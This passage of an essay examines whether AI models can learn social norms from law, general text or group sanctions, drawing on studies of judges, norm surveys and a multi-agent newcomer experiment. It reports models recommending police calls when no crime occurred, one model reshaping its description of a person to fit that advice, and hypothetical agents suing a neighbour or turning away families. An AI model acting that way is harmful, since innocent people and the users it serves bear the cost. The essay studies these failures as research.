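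Arbel's experiments don't test a model trained mainly on law, because companies train the models he used on huge amounts of web text, including comment sections where people argue about who was careless. He considers this broad training an advantage. His results suggest that broad text teaches a model lay judgements that contradict doctrine, at least as a general pattern, but they can't show how much of this a model would learn from law alone. Legal text may contain some of these judgements, because judges often discuss what is customary, and Jaeger and Sommers both published in law reviews. Arbel also accepts that he can't entirely rule out that the original studies leaked into the training data.

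### Models and judges

Models can also follow legal rules more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

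Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o and of students who took part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it "a formalist judge". *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, describes the human result more mildly, with the defendant's good or bad qualities influencing judges "at the margins".

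Models may resemble students because both learn law mostly by reading it. Published opinions explain decisions by citing precedent, even when other things influenced the judge. Pound noticed something similar in right-of-way cases. Training data made up of opinions would contain the stated reasons thousands of times but the unstated ones hardly ever.

But GPT-4o was formalist even though its training text went well beyond law. The prompt may have mattered more. Arbel asked models for ordinary people's opinions and got answers that resembled them, while Posner and Saran presented a legal appeal and got answers that followed doctrine, as one would expect from a prompt worded like a court case.

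Formalism isn't necessarily a fault in a judge. Many people would prefer that a war crimes appeal not depend on how likeable the defendant seems, and Kolt and colleagues list formalism among the interpretive methods that developers could choose for an AI system. But it is a problem in a model meant to predict what courts will do, or to learn from judgments what judges care about.

### When to call the police

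The law defines what counts as a crime, but whether to report something is largely a social question, and models have answered it badly. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain and colleagues (2024) showed models home security videos and asked, separately, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. The models often recommended calling even when they had answered that there was no crime.

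The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints an example in which GPT-4 first described a person as "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers" and answered that there was no crime. When asked whether to call the police, it described the same person as lingering suspiciously and going through what looked like someone else's mail, and recommended calling. Human annotators had described the person as a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door.

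The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a resident might sensibly report a man trying car doors before he has stolen anything. The example is troubling because the description changed along with the question. Overall, Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in around 40% of videos without a crime, which Jain and colleagues think is more often than residents would call. The researchers took account of the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and the neighbourhood. They attribute more than 60% of the decision to other features of the videos, and consider that arbitrary.

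These models are at least two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, and their developers did not train them mainly on law. But more legal text would probably not have helped. Criminal judgments nearly always concern incidents that led to a charge, so they would give a model many examples of calls to the police that turned out to be justified and few of calls that needlessly embarrassed someone, such as a delivery driver. The model would also need examples of people who looked out of the window, recognised a visitor and did nothing, in order to judge when a call is reasonable.

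### What a contract leaves out

A model trained on law may not interpret even legal documents well. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield gave a reason in their 2019 paper on incomplete contracts, the source of Nay's comparison between contracts and instructions to AI. The parties to a contract leave out even situations they can foresee, because describing them all would take too long.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and because the reward doesn't mention vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around it. The worker takes for granted that the employer doesn't want broken vases, that other people would think badly of someone who broke one on purpose, and that a court would probably side with the employer. The contract can be short because shared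 norms and legal institutions fill in what it leaves out, and the robot needs access to them too.

Legal text states some background norms. Courts have filled gaps in many contracts, and legislatures have turned some of the results into general rules, such as the rule that goods from a merchant must be fit for their ordinary purpose. But judges and legislatures often refer to norms without spelling them out. A statute that calls for "reasonable" notice or "good faith" relies on readers to know roughly what those terms mean in practice. Gaps that everyone would fill in the same way seldom cause a lawsuit, so the most widely shared assumptions are among the least likely to appear in a judgment.

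Filling gaps too freely can also be a mistake. Bernstein's grain merchants wanted their tribunal to enforce the written terms and ignore custom. An AI agent that kept adding unstated conditions to its instructions could be as unhelpful as one that took them literally, and its user might not notice the additions. But anyone deciding whether to set a custom aside still has to know what it is.

An AI agent with only legal text to go on could easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose the woman in Oak Run tells it to get her compensated for the hay and assumes, without saying so, that it will phone the cattle's owner first. Instead, it checks the statutes, finds evidence that he drove the cattle in deliberately, files a claim in small claims court and wins $400.

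## Whether other text or direct social experience can supply the missing norms

An agent that had learned from advice columns as well as statutes would probably have phoned the cattle's owner before filing a claim. Most of what people write isn't law, and much of it concerns how neighbours, guests and colleagues ought to behave. The optimistic view is that a model trained on all this writing already has most of the norms that legal text leaves out. *Social Chemistry 101* shows that people can put many everyday norms into words, and the broadly trained models in Arbel's study judged carelessness somewhat as laypeople do. Neither result shows how accurate models are about everyday norms in general.

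### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four AI models could predict social norms in the United States. The researchers paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked the models to estimate the average rating for every scenario. They then calculated how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the actual averages.

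| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers. Even so, the models predicted the average, while participants gave their own opinions. Someone who knows that most Americans are lukewarm about kissing at the movies, but doesn't mind it personally, would score badly by answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge what is appropriate are mostly estimating a shared standard. The same group later compared six models with 320 people's estimates of the norms in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*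 (2026), and the models still did clearly better on average.

The models in the 2025 study tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people gave it 6.4, probably because they pictured hymn books and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, though people gave it 4.0, perhaps because mumbling is the most considerate way to talk there. All four overrated kissing at the movies, giving it between 6.1 and 7.5 against a human average of 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that fiction may often show romance in cinemas but pay little attention to the people sitting nearby. They admit that these explanations are speculative, and the church example may show only that "reading" is ambiguous. But because the models share errors, asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

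A model that predicts ratings well may still behave badly. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that accuracy on fixed-format tests is a poor guide to how well models work with people in conversation. Similarly, the models' advice about the home security videos did not always match their judgments.

### Ninety societies

The American result does not carry over well to other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used data from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which was presented in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in ten situations) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4,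 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for every scenario.

Within a typical society, the models' estimates correlated with the real averages at between 0.83 and 0.87. A model can do well on that measure by matching judgments that people nearly everywhere share, such as that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. To isolate the differences between societies, the researchers compared the spread of the model's 90 estimates for each scenario with the spread of the 90 survey averages. On average, the models' spread was only 43% to 49% as wide. If one society rated a behaviour at 1 and another at −1, a model would typically estimate about 0.5 and −0.5.

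In that example, the model at least puts the two societies in the right order, but the actual models often got the order wrong. Across societies, their estimates for a given scenario correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

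The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In general, the models did best on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because writers discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly, though they call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If they are right, general text has a milder version of legal text's fault. Writers concentrate on conduct that causes controversy, much as judges write about conduct that leads to lawsuits, and few people in any country write about matters such as how loudly one may talk on a bus.

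Asking the models in the local language helped a little. It removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model, but the extra variation wasn't consistently more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's answers were second closest to its US estimates.

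The models were also poor at judging how norms had changed over time. For 26 societies and 120 scenarios, the researchers could compare the new survey with one from around 2000 to 2003. They asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, but the other models were right only 46% to 52% of the time.

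Legal text has an advantage here because a statute states the place it governs and the date it took effect, while someone complaining online about a loud phone call on a train seldom mentions the country. Training may therefore blend the manners of many places and decades. This is only one possible explanation, since Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts failed to draw it out.

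In the average society, about 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But in the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's. The survey's results on belief in God and other values also tracked those of representative surveys fairly closely. Biased sampling probably explains some of the mismatch over which societies are stricter, but it is unlikely to explain why the models make societies look so alike.

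The failure also varies by model and society. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the local averages than 82% of respondents did, but GPT-5.4 came closer than only 46%. In one society, GPT-5.4 came closer than just 2% of respondents.

### Norms that nobody can state

A deeper problem is that people may be unable to write some norms down even if they try. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, distinguish explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit norms, which they can't. Laws, regulations and proverbs are explicit. The distance to keep from someone in conversation is implicit. People from the same culture notice when a stranger stands too close, but they can't give a rule that covers friends, lifts and noisy bars. People also enforce implicit norms without being able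 to explain why.

If that is right, even a perfect collection of rules would leave out much of social life. Text might still teach implicit norms, because it can display a norm without stating it. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat people as if they used a language model in their heads to answer the question, "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" In their theory, new explicit norms are stored in memory and affect behaviour only when the person recalls them. Implicit norms are stored in the model's weights and are learned from repeated examples, without anyone having to put them into words.

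The theory assumes that a model trained on enough of a culture's writing closely reflects what adults in that culture have absorbed. Strimling and colleagues' results support the assumption for Americans. Hardly anyone has written down how appropriate it is to sigh in an elevator, yet the models' estimates for such scenarios were close to the public's. The courts' unstated rules about privacy are a similar case within legal text.

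But a model can learn a norm this way only if people write about it often enough and in enough detail. A novelist may write that a man stood too close to a woman and that she stepped back. From thousands of such passages, a model could learn that closeness can offend, who tends to mind, and what they do about it. It would learn much less about the distance itself, because novelists don't measure it. A chatbot hardly needs that information, but developers of a delivery robot would need to get it from video or sensors. The poor results for talking and reading newspapers suggest that a norm can be too ordinary for people to write about much, even though they could state it if asked.

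### A newcomer shut out of the debate

Some norms are too new or too local to appear in any training text, such as the habits of a team that formed last month. People learn these by watching what others do and noticing who is shunned. Gillian Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out which norms a group enforces from how its members behave and sanction each other. In October 2026 she and five colleagues published *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models have this ability. They gave a small community of AI agents a rule and added a newcomer that didn't know it.

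The agents debated each difficult multiple-choice question for three rounds. Two of them, both running GPT-5-nano, knew the rule and always followed it. The newcomer ran Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model that benefited considerably from seeing the others' reasoning. If the newcomer's last message had followed the rule, the other two shared their answers with it. Otherwise it got only "No response." Across the 50 questions, the newcomer at first mostly watched the others talk, then increasingly took part.

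Wynn and colleagues invented 48 rules so that no model could know them from training. Some governed form, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including a star. Others involved made-up words, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The rules are deliberately silly, but the researchers point out that real groups also enforce arbitrary rules about dress and greetings, and often punish violations with silence rather than an explanation.

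In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It mostly failed to follow the rules, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, well below what it achieved when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, also mostly failed to follow them with memory alone.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's message before sending it. They tried four designs:

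- Direct Edit shows the model transcripts of the other agents and asks it to make the message consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first asks for a one- or two-sentence description of the rule, then applies it.
- Theory of Mind keeps a running estimate of what each agent believes the rule to be.
- Contrastive compares the insiders' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal.

These modules raised compliance considerably, though unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with about 61% of messages following the rule. Results for Infer + Edit depended heavily on the underlying model, with compliance of 6% for Qwen3 8B, 12% for GPT-5-nano and 63% for Gemma 4 31B. Compliance was highest, at 61%, for rules that required inserting a symbol or phrase, and averaged 17% for rules about using a word an exact number of times. Failures on these counting rules may be weak evidence about learning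 norms, since a model can work out a rule and still miscount.

Part of the improvement probably came from telling the modules what to look for. The newcomer's own instructions never mention a rule, and tell it only to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if others won't engage. Three of the four modules are told in some form that a hidden norm exists. The fourth, Direct Edit, is not told this, and it did best by imitating the others in the discussion without looking at what got the newcomer excluded.

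### Copying the wrong things

Imitation works as long as the rule is the only thing the insiders have in common. Wynn and colleagues next gave individual insiders personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular word, and the newcomers copied these too. In general, the better a module followed the real rule, the more irrelevant habits it picked up. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the rule, which was to include a lightning bolt, but it also treated a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required in every message.

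To tell a norm from a habit, a newcomer has to know what happens when the behaviour is missing. For any behaviour $h$, the relevant quantity is

$$\Delta(h)=P(\text{refusal}\mid h\text{ missing})-P(\text{refusal}\mid h\text{ present})$$

with the rest of the message unchanged and every other requirement met. In this community, $\Delta$ is 1 for the enforced rule and 0 for a personal habit. How often the insiders use a star is no help in estimating it. The newcomer could find out by sending a message with a lightning bolt and no star, and seeing whether anyone answered. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which do take account of refusals, copied somewhat less than the others but still copied.

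In the last experiment, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying them left fewer words for the task. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Performance fell steeply in almost every version, whereas a newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in a module, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. The drop was greatest for the versions that had copied most before, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage. They contrast this with experiments on preschool children, who also imitate pointless actions but do so less when it disadvantages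 them.

No child or adult has taken this test, so the contrast with children is only suggestive. An adult who kept receiving "No response." might also take a long time to think of writing "drendal". The newcomer was a small model, as were most of the models in the modules. The rules were also artificial, so the results don't show that a model would struggle with ordinary manners, which it has already learned a lot about in training.

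Real communities are easier to learn from in some ways, because people explain themselves, give hints and forgive beginners. But the insiders' refusals were immediate and never mistaken, whereas a real neighbour who is annoyed may not show it for weeks.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms by observing its sanctions. The memory-only newcomer didn't adopt them, but this wasn't a full test of the theory, in which implicit norms form slowly as experience changes the network's weights. The newcomer's weights stayed fixed. An agent whose developers regularly retrained it on its own encounters might do better, though it would also learn whatever else the group did.

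### Prejudice without a repeal date

A system that learned a group's norms perfectly could still learn bad ones. It would have learned in Oak Run to look down on Doug Heinz for suing, even though the law was on his side. Sanctions reflect what the people who can impose them want, and a forum's most active members or a town's oldest families have more influence over them than people who have left or keep quiet.

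Surveys count people more equally, but an average can hide a prejudice. "Kissing at the movies" doesn't specify who is kissing, and some respondents who accept it from one couple would object to it from another. Researchers also can't ask about some behaviors in some places, and the global survey left out its questions about kissing in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

None of these sources has the public authority that is law's main attraction for Nay and for Kolt and colleagues. The users of r/AmITheAsshole, for example, were not elected. Law can be just as prejudiced, and often has been, but a bad statute has a text that people can quote, challenge in court and repeal. An implicit norm has no such text, and Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't be reasoned out of one, because "repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection." If a language model picks up a prejudice in the same way, it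 may never state it, and critics will have no specific text to challenge.

A developer can reduce the danger by building an assistant that knows norms but doesn't enforce them. Such an assistant could usefully warn a new tenant that the neighbours resent barbecues on the balcony, but it wouldn't side with the neighbours by refusing to help the tenant plan one. Most of the benefit of teaching norms to AI comes from informing people about them, which requires accurate information but not a fair norm.

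### Law as a floor

An agent that acts for people can't always stay neutral, however. Suppose the residents of an American apartment building expect families with children to keep off the roof terrace. An agent that managed bookings and learned from complaints would start turning families away. American housing law generally forbids landlords to discriminate against families with children, so an agent that also checked its plans against the law wouldn't do this. Combining the two sources is attractive because the law can set limits on the agent's behavior while social norms guide it within those limits.

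Kolt and colleagues' lower bound and Nay's scheme both have this structure, though Nay leaves what lies above the floor to the user, and Kolt and colleagues leave it to other alignment methods. Wynn and colleagues want agents that can adapt to whichever group they join. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes that communities decide which obligations to attach to each kind of AI agent. Its precedent is maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, without anyone supposing that the ship is a person. These obligations would specify which explicit and implicit norms apply to the agent and on what grounds others may sanction it.

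The floor is the easier part to build because laws are explicit, so a system can look them up when it needs them instead of relying on what it absorbed in training. But pasting the housing statute into an agent's instructions may not be enough. Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually prevail over explicit ones when the two conflict, and they compare this to the finding that changing a model's weights controls its behaviour more reliably than prompting does. If so, an agent that had absorbed the building's norm against children might read the statute narrowly. A separate program that checks the agent's actions, like the guardrails in Nay's 2025 paper, would be less exposed to that problem.

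When a norm calls for something illegal, as on the roof terrace, legislatures and courts have already settled the conflict, and an agent should follow them in all but extreme cases. When the law is stricter than the norm, as with rolling stops, someone has to decide whether the usual leniency extends to machines. American regulators decided this for Tesla. They were better placed to do so than the company because they answer to the public and did not profit from selling the cars.

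When two groups' norms conflict and the law is silent, no established authority decides between them. In the case of the 5 a.m. smoothie, Nay's scheme would favour the blender's owner, while an agent that learned from sanctions would favour whoever could impose the heaviest ones on it. Leaving the decision to the community requires someone to decide first whether the community is the household, the building or the city. Until then, the developer decides by default, through its choice of training text and its instructions to the model, which is what learning from law was meant to avoid. Residents could agree on an hour before which nobody runs a blender, and an agent could follow that rule as easily as an ordinance, but most buildings will never hold a meeting to set such a rule.
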